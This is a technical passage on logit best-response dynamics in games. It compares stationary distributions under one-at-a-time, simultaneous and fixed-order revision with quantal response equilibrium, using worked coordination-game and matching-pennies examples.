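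The same reasoning applies to networks in which each player plays a coordination game with every neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. Blume shows that the potential of the whole network is the sum of the potentials of the neighbouring pairs. In a line of three players at λ = 1, all three choose A 65% of the time. The middle player, who has two neighbours, chooses A with probability 0.836, and each end player with probability 0.780. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) studies such networks when players see only their neighbours' latest actions, and notes that at finite λ the probability of the best joint action stays clearly below one.

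In coordination games, the shape of the network does not affect which joint action has the highest potential, because each pair's potential is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The shape does matter when neighbours prefer to choose different actions. Three players in a line can all differ from their neighbours by alternating. In a triangle, at least one pair must match, and six of the eight joint actions tie for the highest potential.

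At infinite λ, where players never make mistakes, the uniqueness result fails. In the two-player game, play that reaches AA or BB stays there forever, and from AB it is equally likely to end at either. Large networks behave differently, as *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) shows for players on a square grid who interact with their four nearest neighbours. Suppose the payoff when both choose A is 4 instead of 2. A is then the best response for any player with at least one neighbour who chooses A. Two adjacent players who choose A will never switch, and A spreads from them to the entire grid. A single player who chooses A starts this spread with probability 4/5, because that player and the four neighbours are equally likely to revise first, and the spread starts if a neighbour does. Random revision order and a few initial differences between players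 can thus partly replace the noise in the smaller game.

### Mistakes that do not depend on payoffs

In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, published models in which players usually choose a best response but make a mistake with a small fixed probability. Unlike under the logit rule, this probability does not depend on how much payoff the mistake loses. Blume compares this "mistakes model" with the logit rule in *Population Games* and finds that both select the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-action coordination games as the noise vanishes.

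With two players and a fixed mistake rate of 10%, play is at AA 45% of the time and at BB 45% of the time, because leaving either takes one mistake. A fixed mistake rate favors one equilibrium only in a larger population. Suppose ten players each respond to the other nine, and A is better if more than three of the nine choose it. Moving from everyone choosing B to everyone choosing A then requires fewer mistakes than moving back, and at a 10% mistake rate, everyone choosing A is 729 times as likely as everyone choosing B. Under the logit rule with λ = 1 and payoffs averaged over the other nine players, the ratio is exp(5), or about 148. With two players, the logit ratio is still 2.7, because a mistake lowers a player's payoff more at AA than at BB.

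*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) examines how far this agreement extends, using rules in which the log-odds of choosing one action over the other are an increasing function of the payoff difference. If a payoff advantage of a given size favours A as much as it would favour B, small noise in a large population always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. The logit rule and the rule with a fixed mistake probability both have this symmetry. For any rule without it, Blume constructs a coordination game in which the other equilibrium is selected.

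For example, suppose the ten players mistakenly choose B 10% of the time when A is better, but mistakenly choose A only 0.1% of the time when B is better. Everyone choosing B is then about 1,900 times as likely as everyone choosing A. Blume also cites Bergin and Lipman's result that, without restrictions on the noise, a modeller can choose noise that selects any equilibrium. Whether risk-dominant play is selected therefore depends on an assumption about mistakes, which is fairly natural when the actions differ only in their payoffs.

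### Games without a potential

In matching pennies, each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Auletta and colleagues show that if both players revise equally often, each of the four joint actions has probability 1/4 in the stationary distribution for every λ.

The players' behaviour still depends strongly on λ. At HH, player 2 wants to switch to T. At HT, player 1 wants to switch to T. At TT, player 2 wants to switch back to H, and at TH, player 1 does too. At λ = 1, each of these moves has probability 0.440 per step, and each move in the opposite direction has probability 0.060, so play completes a net lap of the four joint actions about every 10.5 steps. At λ = 0, play has no tendency to cycle in either direction. Physicists call this circulation a probability current, and *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies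 in evolutionary games* (2015) attributes it to a driving force that destroys detailed balance. In this game, λ cannot be estimated from a record of only how often each joint action occurred.

Kolmogorov's criterion shows which games have this problem. Detailed balance holds if and only if, for every closed loop of joint actions, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions. Under the logit rule, the ratio of the two products is exp(λ times the sum of the movers' payoff gains around the loop). In the coordination game, the loop from AA through BA, BB and AB back to AA has gains of −2, 1, −1 and 2, which sum to zero, so the ratio is 1. In matching pennies, each of the four moves has a gain of 2, so the ratio at λ = 1 is exp(8), or about 3,000.

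*Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that loops in which only one player moves always pass the test. Blume shows that it is enough to check four-step loops in which two players each switch and switch back. The gains around every such loop add up to zero exactly when the game has a potential, so under the logit rule detailed balance holds in potential games and no others.

Without a potential, the stationary distribution also depends on how often each player revises. If player 1, who wants the coins to match, revises three times as often as player 2 in matching pennies, the coins match 69% of the time at λ = 1, because player 1 is more often the last to revise. The stationary distribution's conditional probabilities also differ from the logit choice probabilities. When both players revise equally often, the distribution is uniform, so player 1 shows H half the time when player 2 shows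 H, although the logit rule gives a probability of 0.881. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, find that stationary distributions of such dynamics always exist in models where people choose between two options, whereas what they call Gibbs equilibria typically do not unless people are very much alike.

### Games that are close to a potential game

Many games are close to being potential games. Candogan and colleagues measure the distance between two games by δ, the largest difference between them in what any player gains by changing only their own action. They show how to find the closest potential game by convex optimisation, and prove that the stationary distribution of the original game is close to the Gibbs distribution of that potential game. The probability of each joint action differs by at most λδ(m − 1) between the two distributions, where m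 is the number of joint actions.

For example, suppose player 1 gets 2.1 instead of 2 at AA in the coordination game. The gains around the loop now add up to −0.1. The closest potential game spreads this discrepancy over the four moves, so δ = 0.025. At λ = 1 the bound is 0.075, but the actual differences are far smaller:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution | 0.6219 | 0.0823 | 0.0780 | 0.2179 |
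| Gibbs distribution of the closest potential game | 0.6221 | 0.0821 | 0.0781 | 0.2177 |

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the small error. It splits a game's payoff gains into a part that a potential can represent and a part that circulates. When λ is small and players revise equally often, the circulating part has no first-order effect on the stationary distribution. It mainly affects the current, as in matching pennies, where the payoff gains have only a circulating part.

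They apply this to vehicles that announce priority levels at a junction without signals. These games have no potential, because when two vehicles on crossing paths announce the same level, only one can go first. For an eight-vehicle junction, even the best-fitting potential leaves one fifth of the incentives unexplained, measured by squared payoff gains.

As λ grows, the bound of Candogan and colleagues becomes too large to be useful, but they prove that all the probability still moves to joint actions whose potential is within 4δ(m − 1) of the highest. In the example, this margin is 0.3 and the potential of BB is 1.05 below that of AA, so all the probability moves to AA.

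The guarantees weaken quickly as the number of players grows. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and with δ = 0.025 and λ = 1 the bound allows any distribution. Large populations can be sensitive to small departures from a potential. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) adds a weak matching-pennies component, of strength 0.1, to a hawk-dove game, where each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action. The two equilibria are equally likely without this component, but one becomes clearly more likely with it. *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies in evolutionary games* reports a similar effect on a square grid. Players on alternate squares stop being interchangeable, and the sign of the added component determines which group gains the advantage.

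## Logit dynamics when players revise together or in a fixed order

In many laboratory experiments, players don't revise one at a time. They all choose at once, see the result, and then choose again. Revising together can change the stationary distribution even when the choice rule and λ stay the same. In the coordination game at λ = 1, both players choose A 61% of the time when they revise one at a time, but 48% when they revise together.

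### Two players who revise at the same time

Let σᵢ(yᵢ | x₋ᵢ) be the logit probability that player i chooses yᵢ when the others are currently playing x₋ᵢ. Under simultaneous revision, the probability of moving from x to y is the product of these probabilities over all players:

P(x, y) = Π σᵢ(yᵢ | x₋ᵢ).

Each player responds to the others' actions in the previous round. In the coordination game at λ = 1, the transition probabilities are as follows.

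| From | To AA | To AB | To BA | To BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| AB | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.644 | 0.087 |
| BA | 0.237 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| BB | 0.072 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.534 |

After a mismatch, the players usually swap actions, because each tends to copy the other's last action. Every entry of the transition matrix is positive, so the process has a unique stationary distribution and converges to it from any start. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, prove uniqueness and convergence for any number of players, even if their finite λ values differ.

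When two players revise together, the stationary distribution is the product of two marginals, one for each player. Each player's next action depends only on the other player's current action and on the player's own independent noise, so if the current actions are independent, the next actions are too. Any fixed starting point, such as AB, counts as independent play, so the actions stay independent after every step. The stationary distribution is the limit of these distributions, and a limit of independent distributions is also independent.

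The process consists of two separate chains. In one, player 1's action in round 1 affects player 2's in round 2, which affects player 1's in round 3, and so on. The other starts with player 2's action in round 1. Each chain is identical to the line of people described earlier, in which everyone responds to the person just before them. The two actions in a round belong to different chains, so they are independent, but each player's action depends on the other's in the previous round. If player 1 chooses A now, player 2 chooses A in the next round with probability 0.881.

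### The marginals of a 2x2 game

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues derive the marginals from four conditional probabilities. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that player 1 chooses A after seeing player 2 choose A and B respectively, and let t₁ and t₂ be the same probabilities for player 2. If x and y are the stationary probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A, then

x = s₁y + s₂(1 − y) and y = t₁x + t₂(1 − x).

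Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (s₂ + (s₁ − s₂)t₂) / (1 − (s₁ − s₂)(t₁ − t₂)),

and exchanging the roles of the players gives

y = (t₂ + (t₁ − t₂)s₂) / (1 − (s₁ − s₂)(t₁ − t₂)).

The denominator is positive at any finite λ, because both differences lie strictly between −1 and 1. The four joint probabilities are then xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y). Aguirre Salazar and colleagues justify this last step on the grounds that the game is 2x2, but the argument above needs only that there are two players, who could have any number of actions.

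In the coordination game at λ = 1, s₁ = t₁ = 0.881 and s₂ = t₂ = 0.269. The formula gives x = y = 0.433/0.626 = 0.693. One-at-a-time revision gives the same probability but a different joint distribution.

| Revision at λ = 1 | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.610 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.225 |
| Simultaneous | 0.480 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.094 |

The players mismatch in 43% of rounds under simultaneous revision, compared with 17% under one-at-a-time revision. When player 2 plays A, player 1 also plays A 88% of the time under one-at-a-time revision. Under simultaneous revision, player 1 plays A 69% of the time whether player 2 plays A or B, so someone who saw the joint actions in random order would find no sign that the players were trying to coordinate.

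In a two-player game, each player's long-run action frequencies are the same under every revision rule in which that player's probability of revising in each step does not depend on current play. This holds even if the game has no potential. Suppose player 1 revises with probability r in each step, alone or together with player 2. In the long run x stays constant, so x = (1 − r)x + r(s₁y + s₂(1 − y)). The r cancels, leaving the same equation as before. In Ochs's version of matching pennies at λ = 1, for example, Row chooses U 59% of the time and Column chooses L 46% of the time under all these rules.

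Joint play can differ greatly between the two revision rules. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* considers coordination games in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, such as one where matching on either A or B gives each player a payoff of 1 and mismatching gives 0. Under simultaneous revision, each of the four joint actions has stationary probability 1/4 at every λ, so the players match half the time, compared with 98% of the time at λ = 4 when they revise one at a time. With simultaneous revision, λ affects only the order in which the joint actions occur. When λ is large, players who match keep matching for a long time, and players who mismatch keep swapping actions.

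### Three or more players

The proof of independence fails with three players, because two of them can respond to the same third player. For example, if three players are in a line and each plays the coordination game with every neighbour, both end players respond to the middle player's last action. At λ = 1, each end player chooses A with probability 0.881 if the middle player last chose A, and with probability 0.269 if the middle player last chose B. The end players' actions are therefore correlated. Each chooses A 78.0% of the time, and both do so 66.0% of the time, compared with the 60.9% that independence would imply.

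The middle player's action is still independent of the end players' actions, since the line again contains two separate chains. One goes from the ends to the middle and back, and the other goes from the middle to the ends and back. The same happens in any bipartite network, where players form two groups with links only between the groups. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* proves that the stationary distribution under simultaneous revision in these networks is the product of the two groups' marginal Gibbs distributions. In the line of three, all players choose A with probability 0.660 × 0.836 = 0.552, compared with 0.648 under one-at-a-time revision.

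Each player in a bipartite network therefore chooses A equally often under the two revision rules. The frequencies differ in a triangle, which is not bipartite. When three players each play the coordination game with the other two at λ = 1, each chooses A 92.7% of the time if they revise one at a time and 95.8% if they revise together. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* shows that the expected number of players choosing A differs between the two rules by at most a factor of exp(4λb). To find b, add up the ranges of the potentials on the links removed to make the network bipartite, and choose the links that make this total smallest. In the triangle, removing one link is enough and its potential has range 2, so b = 2 and the factor at λ = 1 is exp(8), or about 3,000. The bound is informative only when λ or b is very small.

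### When simultaneous revision is reversible

A Markov chain is reversible if it satisfies detailed balance. When players revise one at a time, the logit dynamics are reversible in every potential game. When all players revise simultaneously, the dynamics are reversible if and only if the game is a local interaction game, according to the main theorem of the same paper. In a local interaction game, the players are nodes of a network, each link is a two-player potential game, and a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from that player's links. Every two-player potential game is a local interaction game with a single link.

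The paper defines the potential as a cost. With the payoff convention used here, let n be the number of players and define

K(x, y) = Σ Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − (n − 2)Φ(x),

where the sum runs over the players i. In a potential game, the probability of moving from x to y under simultaneous revision is exp(λK(x, y)) / Σ exp(λK(x, z)), with z running over all joint actions. This holds because replacing each player's payoff by the potential, and subtracting (n − 2)Φ(x), changes every exponent for moves from x by the same amount. If K(x, y) = K(y, x) for all x and y, then

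π(x) ∝ Σ exp(λK(x, z))

satisfies detailed balance, because the sum cancels the denominator of the transition probability and leaves exp(λK(x, y)) on one side and exp(λK(y, x)) on the other.

If a potential depends on only two players, K(x, y) equals Φ(y₁, x₂) + Φ(x₁, y₂), which does not change when x and y are swapped. Sums of such potentials have the same symmetry, so every local interaction game is reversible. The proof of the converse subtracts two-player potentials from Φ, one pair at a time, until the remainder is zero wherever at most two players deviate from a reference joint action. Because K is symmetric, the remainder must then be zero everywhere, so Φ is a sum of two-player potentials.

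Suppose instead that three players each get 1 if all choose A, and 0 otherwise. This is a potential game, but its potential cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on at most two players' choices. Here K(AAA, BBB) = −1, while K(BBB, AAA) = 0. At λ = 1, the loop AAA → AAB → BBB → AAA is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as its reverse.

With two players, the closed form reduces to the product found above. The sum over z splits into two factors:

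Σ exp(λΦ(z₁, x₂)) × Σ exp(λΦ(x₁, z₂)),

where the first sum runs over z₁ and the second over z₂. The first factor is proportional to player 2's marginal probability of x₂ under the Gibbs distribution, and the second is proportional to player 1's marginal probability of x₁. In the coordination game at λ = 1, AA has the weight (exp(2) + 1)² = 70.4 out of a total of 12.107² = 146.6, which is 0.480.

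### Revision in a fixed order

Players may also take turns. In potential games the stationary distribution is still the Gibbs distribution, because each player's revision preserves it, and so does a round in which every player revises once, in any order. But detailed balance fails. In the coordination game at λ = 1, with player 1 always going first, 6.4% of rounds start at AA and end at AB, while 2.0% start at AB and end at AA.

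Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. A Gibbs sampler draws from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time from its conditional distribution given the current values of the others. In a game, the variables are the players' actions, and the logit rule gives the conditional distributions.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduces the "logistic stochastic best response equilibrium", the stationary distribution over joint actions when players revise in a fixed order, each by the logit rule given the others' current actions. Yu, Song and Ermon wanted a model that assigns probabilities directly to joint behaviour, whereas logit QRE defines them only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations.

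The definition extends to Markov games, in which the players' actions also affect the next state. The construction works backwards from the last period, where payoffs are the immediate rewards and the fixed-order dynamics in each state give a joint distribution of actions. In earlier periods, the dynamics run again, but a player's payoff from a joint action is the immediate reward plus the expected value of later periods, including a bonus for the entropy of the player's own later choices.

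Yu and colleagues call the conditional distributions compatible if a single joint distribution has all of them as its conditionals. The stationary distribution then has those conditionals, and the process is a true Gibbs sampler. Their example is players who share a reward, but the conditionals are compatible in all potential games and no others. If π has logit conditionals, then when player i changes action, log π changes by λ times the change in player i's payoff, so (log π)/λ is a potential.

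When the players' logit responses are not compatible, the process is a "pseudo-Gibbs sampler", and its stationary distribution depends on the order in which players move. In matching pennies at λ = 1, the coins match 88% of the time just after player 1, who wants them to match, has moved, but only 12% of the time just after player 2 has moved. An analyst therefore has to specify the order of moves and when in each round to record play.

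Yu and colleagues cite evidence that pseudo-Gibbs samplers work well when the conditionals are estimated from a large dataset, because the stationary distribution's own conditionals then nearly match the estimated ones. Such estimates are almost compatible because they come from one joint distribution. Logit responses come from payoffs instead and can be far from compatible, as in matching pennies.

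### Which equilibrium survives as λ grows

When players revise one at a time in a potential game, only the joint actions with the highest potential keep a positive probability as λ goes to infinity. Economists call joint actions that keep a positive probability stochastically stable. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) characterises them for any revision rule that gives each possible group of players a fixed probability of being the group that revises.

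The waste of a transition is the total payoff that the revising players give up by not choosing best responses to the others' current actions. At large λ, the probability of the transition is roughly exp(−λ × waste). A tree for a joint action s has one arrow leaving every other joint action, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to s. Each arrow is a transition, and the waste of the tree is the sum of the wastes of its arrows. A joint action is stochastically stable if and only if it has a tree whose waste is the smallest among the trees for all joint actions.

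In the coordination game with simultaneous revision, the minimum tree waste is 2 for AA, 3 for each mismatch and 4 for BB, so AA is selected. As λ grows, the mismatches disappear more slowly than under one-at-a-time revision. At λ = 4, each mismatch still has a probability of 1.8%, while the probability of BB is close to zero.

With three players, occasional joint revision can change which profile is selected. Suppose all three get 5 if everyone chooses A, 4 if exactly one chooses B, 0 if exactly two choose B, and 4 if everyone chooses B. AAA has the highest potential. When players revise one at a time, moving from AAA to BBB requires a first mistake that loses 1 and a second that loses 4, for a total of 5. If all three revise together, two players can switch to B at once, and each expects to lose only 1 because each expects the others to stay at A. These losses total 2, and the third player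 then does best by switching to B. Leaving BBB requires a loss of 4 in either case. BBB is therefore selected whenever joint revision has a fixed positive probability.

The effect also occurs when λ is not extreme. At λ = 2, players who revise one at a time are at AAA 65% of the time and at BBB 9%. If all three revise together in one step out of ten, these shares become 16% and 77%. Bosshard (2016), in *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games*, describes a similar three-player example from a 2014 paper by Coucheney and colleagues. He also reports their result that two players who sometimes revise alone and sometimes together still end up at the highest potential.

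Selection of the highest potential is therefore a "knife-edge" result (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016, *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*). It can fail even when players revise one at a time in slightly wider classes of games, such as weighted potential games, where each player's payoff changes are a fixed multiple of the changes in potential.

A weaker result holds for a wider range of revision rules. A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating alone. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove that only strict Nash equilibria are stochastically stable if each player sometimes revises alone and a series of best responses by single players can lead from any joint action to a strict Nash equilibrium. This is true whatever other groups revise together. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, had proved a similar result for games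 in which every Nash equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies is strict.

Both conditions matter. In a coordination game where players get 1 for matching on either A or B, players who always revise together mismatch half the time, however large λ is. The need for strictness shows in a game where both players get 1 unless both choose B, in which case they get 0. A player facing A is indifferent, so both can switch from A to B at once, each playing a best response to the other's current action. If they always revise together, they are at BB one ninth of the time as λ goes to infinity, although BB is not an equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer use this game to correct their 2010 paper, which had omitted a condition that rules out such ties.

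Marden and Shamma also study how far the usual assumptions can be relaxed while still ensuring that only the profiles with the highest potential are selected. In the three-player example, making joint revision rarer as λ grows is enough. If its probability is exp(−mλ), the probability of leaving AAA by a joint mistake is of order exp(−(2 + m)λ) instead of exp(−2λ), and AAA is selected again once m exceeds 2.

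Symmetric two-action games need no such adjustment if they are supermodular, meaning that an action never becomes less attractive when more of the others choose it. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2014), in *Robust stochastic stability*, show that logit dynamics select the action profile with the highest potential in these games under any revision rule. The coordination game is supermodular. The three-player example is not, because choosing B instead of A lowers a player's payoff by 1 when both others choose A but by 4 when one of them has switched to B. Ties remain an exception, as in the game where A and B give the same payoff.

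## Where the stationary distribution and quantal response equilibrium agree and differ

At λ = 1, each player in the coordination game chooses A 80.4% of the time in logit QRE but only 69.3% of the time in logit best-response dynamics, with the same payoffs and choice rule. The frequencies differ because a QRE player averages payoffs over the opponent's possible actions before applying the logit rule, whereas a player in the dynamics applies the rule to the opponent's current action, and the responses are then averaged over time.

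### Averaging payoffs and averaging responses

Let L(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−λd)) be the logit probability of choosing A when A pays d more than B. In the coordination game, d is 2 against an opponent who chooses A and −1 against one who chooses B. The probability p of A in a QRE and the long-run frequency x of A in the dynamics satisfy

QRE: p = L(2p − (1 − p))

Dynamics: x = xL(2) + (1 − x)L(−1).

In a general game, let π(x₋ᵢ) be the probability that the other players choose x₋ᵢ, and let σᵢ(a | x₋ᵢ) be player i's logit response to it. Then

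QRE: πᵢ(a) ∝ exp(λ Σ π(x₋ᵢ)uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ))

Dynamics: πᵢ(a) = Σ π(x₋ᵢ)σᵢ(a | x₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the others' joint actions. The sum is inside the exponential for QRE and outside the logit rule for the dynamics. The condition for the dynamics holds whenever a player's chance of revising does not depend on current play. Blume and Durlauf describe the contrast as one of information: players know either the others' expected actions or their actual ones.

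The two conditions would give the same frequencies if L were a straight line, but they can differ because L is S-shaped. Suppose the opponent chooses A 69.3% of the time. A's average advantage is then 1.079, and a player who responds to that average chooses A with probability 0.746. A player who sees the opponent's action and responds to it chooses A with probability 0.881 after an A and 0.269 after a B, which averages 0.693. This is lower than 0.746 because L flattens near 1, so seeing an A raises the probability of A too little to offset the drop after a B.

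The dynamics give only one frequency because the right-hand side of their equation is a straight line in x with a slope below one, so it equals x exactly once. The S-shaped curve in the QRE equation can equal x at three points, as it does at λ = 4.

*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) connects the two conditions. In its model, each member of a large population observes the actions of k randomly drawn opponents, computes payoffs as if the sample were the whole population, and responds by the logit rule. For the coordination game, the equilibrium condition is the same as the equation for the dynamics when k = 1, and it approaches the QRE condition as k grows. At λ = 1, the equilibrium frequency of A is 0.693 for k = 1, 0.740 for k = 2, 0.777 for k = 5 and 0.804 in the limit.

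Osawa proves that the equilibrium is unique for any population game when k = 1. For large k, sampling errors have the same effect as a small change in payoffs. In two-action games with random matching, this change favours the worse action. In the coordination game at λ = 1, it lowers the frequency of A by about 0.13/k.

Neither condition requires a potential function. In Ochs's version of matching pennies at λ = 1, Row chooses U 72% of the time in QRE and 59% in the dynamics.

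### The three predictions at λ = 1

The table compares the three joint distributions and the payoffs they produce.

| Coordination game, λ = 1 | AA | AB | BA | BB | Each player chooses A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit QRE | 0.647 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.038 | 0.804 | 1.33 |
| One-at-a-time revision | 0.610 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.693 | 1.45 |
| Simultaneous revision | 0.480 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.094 | 0.693 | 1.05 |

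Players who revise one at a time choose A less often than QRE players but earn more, because they mismatch only 17% of the time, compared with 31%. Most of the difference is at BB, where a player who sees the other choosing B usually keeps choosing B. QRE players cannot react this way because neither sees the other's action. Players who revise together also react, but to actions that the other may be about to change, and they earn the least.

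### One objective for potential games

In a potential game, logit QRE comes from the same objective that the Gibbs distribution maximises. For any distribution μ over joint actions, define

V(μ) = Σ μ(x)Φ(x) + H(μ)/λ,

the expected potential plus entropy divided by λ. Let G be the Gibbs distribution and Z the sum in its denominator, so that λΦ(x) = log G(x) + log Z. Substituting this into V gives

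V(μ) = (log Z)/λ − (1/λ) Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/G(x)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from G, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when μ = G, so the Gibbs distribution is the unique maximiser of V over all joint distributions.

If the players randomise independently, μ is a product of mixed strategies πᵢ and its entropy is the sum of theirs. With the other players' strategies fixed, the part of V that depends on πᵢ is the expected potential plus 1/λ times the entropy of πᵢ. As in the derivation of the logit rule from entropy, V is stationary in πᵢ when πᵢ(a) is proportional to exp(λE[Φ | i plays a]). When player i switches actions, the expected potential changes by the same amount as player i's expected payoff, so this is the QRE condition. The logit QREs are therefore exactly the stationary points of V among independent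 strategies. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) calls this restricted objective the regularised potential function.

Physicists call an independent distribution chosen in this way a mean-field approximation. They use it when particles influence one another and their exact joint distribution is too hard to compute. Wolpert shows in *Information Theory* that independent noisy players are mathematically identical to the particles in such an approximation, with each player's negative payoff corresponding to energy.

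In the coordination game at λ = 1, V is 2.494 for the Gibbs distribution G, 2.321 for the QRE and 2.288 for the stationary distribution under simultaneous revision. Among distributions in which players choose independently, the QRE has the highest V and therefore the smallest divergence from G.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, however, and Wolpert argues that the opposite direction, Σ G(x) log(G(x)/μ(x)), may be the better measure of an approximation. The product of G's marginals is the independent distribution that minimises it. In a two-player potential game, this product is the stationary distribution under simultaneous revision, which is therefore closer to the Gibbs distribution than QRE is by this measure (0.185 against 0.255). *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* leaves open whether the stationary distribution under simultaneous revision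 optimises anything, as the Gibbs distribution does, and the two-player result partly answers that question.

V is strictly concave over joint distributions, so it has one peak. Independent distributions do not form a convex set. For example, an equal mixture of "both choose A" and "both choose B" is perfectly correlated. V can therefore have several stationary points among independent distributions. At λ = 4, its values at the three QREs are 2.000 for p = 0.9997, 0.968 for p = 0.235 and 1.010 for p = 0.024. Among independent distributions, the outer two are local maxima and the middle one is a saddle point. V reaches 2.005 at the Gibbs distribution.

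Games without a potential have no such common objective. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, derive QRE by maximising entropy separately for each player, given that player's expected payoff. The solution is a set of distributions, one per player, that depend on each other, and it need not be unique.

### Correlation from shared shocks

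Players' actions can also be correlated in a game they play only once. In QRE, each player's private payoff shocks are independent of the other's. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, lets the shocks be correlated, for example because both players' payoffs depend partly on the same news. The shocks are normally distributed, and each player sees only their own shocks and not the other's action.

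For the payoffs of the coordination game, Ui proves that the equilibrium is unique if

ρ² > (9/4π)(1 − φ)/(1 + φ),

where ρ² is the variance of each shock and φ is the correlation between the two players' shocks to the same action. With independent shocks, the standard deviation must exceed 0.85. This is the familiar result that QRE is unique when there is enough noise. With φ = 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.20 is enough.

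When the correlation between the players' shocks is close to one, a player chooses A unless the shocks favour B by more than about 0.5. A player at this threshold thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it, and so equally likely to choose A or B, which makes A's expected payoff before shocks 0.5 higher than B's. If the shocks are also small, both players almost always choose A, the risk-dominant action. Logit dynamics select the same action at large λ, but there the players' actions are correlated because players respond to what they have seen. Correlated actions alone therefore do not show that players were reacting to one another.

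### Small λ and payoffs that do not depend on others

When λ is small, the logit rule is nearly linear in payoffs, so averaging payoffs before applying the rule gives nearly the same result as applying the rule first and averaging the choice probabilities. In the coordination game, the frequency of A is 0.5 + 0.125λ + 0.094λ² in both QRE and the dynamics, up to terms of order λ³. At λ = 0.1, it is 51.35% in QRE and 51.34% in the dynamics.

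Under one-at-a-time revision, joint play departs from QRE at smaller λ than the individual frequencies do. At λ = 0.1, the players match 53.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% in QRE, because the correlation between their actions is of order λ. Under simultaneous revision, the players' actions are independent, so joint play is as close to QRE as the individual frequencies are.

When λ is small, there is also only one QRE to compare with. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves that the restricted objective is strictly concave, which makes the QRE unique, when λ times a measure of interaction strength is below 2. For a symmetric two-player coordination game with two actions, this strength is half the change in A's payoff advantage over B when the opponent switches from B to A. In the running example it is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so the QRE is guaranteed to be unique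 for λ below 4/3.

Earlier general arguments used a constant of 1 instead of 2, which would guarantee a unique QRE in the running example only up to λ = 2/3. Wang's constant cannot be improved in general, because when A and B both give a payoff of 1, the strength is 1 and the QRE stops being unique exactly at λ = 2. For a particular game, the resulting bound can still be lower than necessary. The running example has only one QRE up to λ = 3.113.

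The three predictions coincide at every λ if the payoff difference between a player's actions never depends on what the others do. A player's logit response is then the same against every combination of the others' actions, so averaging over those actions doesn't change it. Konno and Ioannides, in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which cooperating costs a player a fixed amount and gives the other player a fixed benefit. If the cost is 1 and λ = 1, each player cooperates with probability 0.269, independently of the other, in all three models.

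Symmetry can also make the stationary distribution and QRE agree. In matching pennies, QRE and both versions of the dynamics give each joint action probability 1/4 when the players revise equally often.

### Large well-mixed populations

Responding to the current average action of many other players is almost the same as responding to their expected average. William Brock and Steven Durlauf studied a population in which everyone chooses +1 or −1. A person who chooses ω gets ω(h + Jm), where m is the average action of the others, h is a private preference for +1, and J is how strongly the person wants to conform.

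The advantage of +1 is 2(h + Jm), so the average logit response to m is tanh(λ(h + Jm)). If everyone correctly expects the average, then

m = tanh(λ(h + Jm)).

Physicists know this equation from the Curie–Weiss model of magnets. *Ising Game on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2021) shows that its solutions are QREs. The coordination game fits the model with A as +1, h = 1/4 and J = 3/4 if each person's payoff is their average payoff from playing it with everyone else. The solution at λ = 1 is m = 0.608, which again gives p = 0.804. This QRE is the same for any population size.

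Now let I people revise one at a time, each seeing the others' current actions. In a large population, a single revision barely moves the average, so random variations largely cancel over many revisions. Blume and Durlauf show that over any fixed period, as I grows, the average follows the differential equation

dm/dt = tanh(λ(h + Jm)) − m.

The average is constant exactly at the solutions of the equilibrium condition. At λ = 4, the middle QRE again separates the starting points that lead to the high equilibrium from those that lead to the low one.

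The stationary distribution describes a longer horizon. Blume and Durlauf derive the probability of each possible average by multiplying two factors, the number of joint actions that have this average and the Gibbs weight of each. Let H(m) be the entropy of choosing +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. For large I, the number of joint actions is roughly exp(I·H(m)), and the potential of each is about I(hm + Jm²/2). The probability of m is therefore roughly proportional to exp(λI·F(m)), where

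F(m) = hm + Jm²/2 + H(m)/λ.

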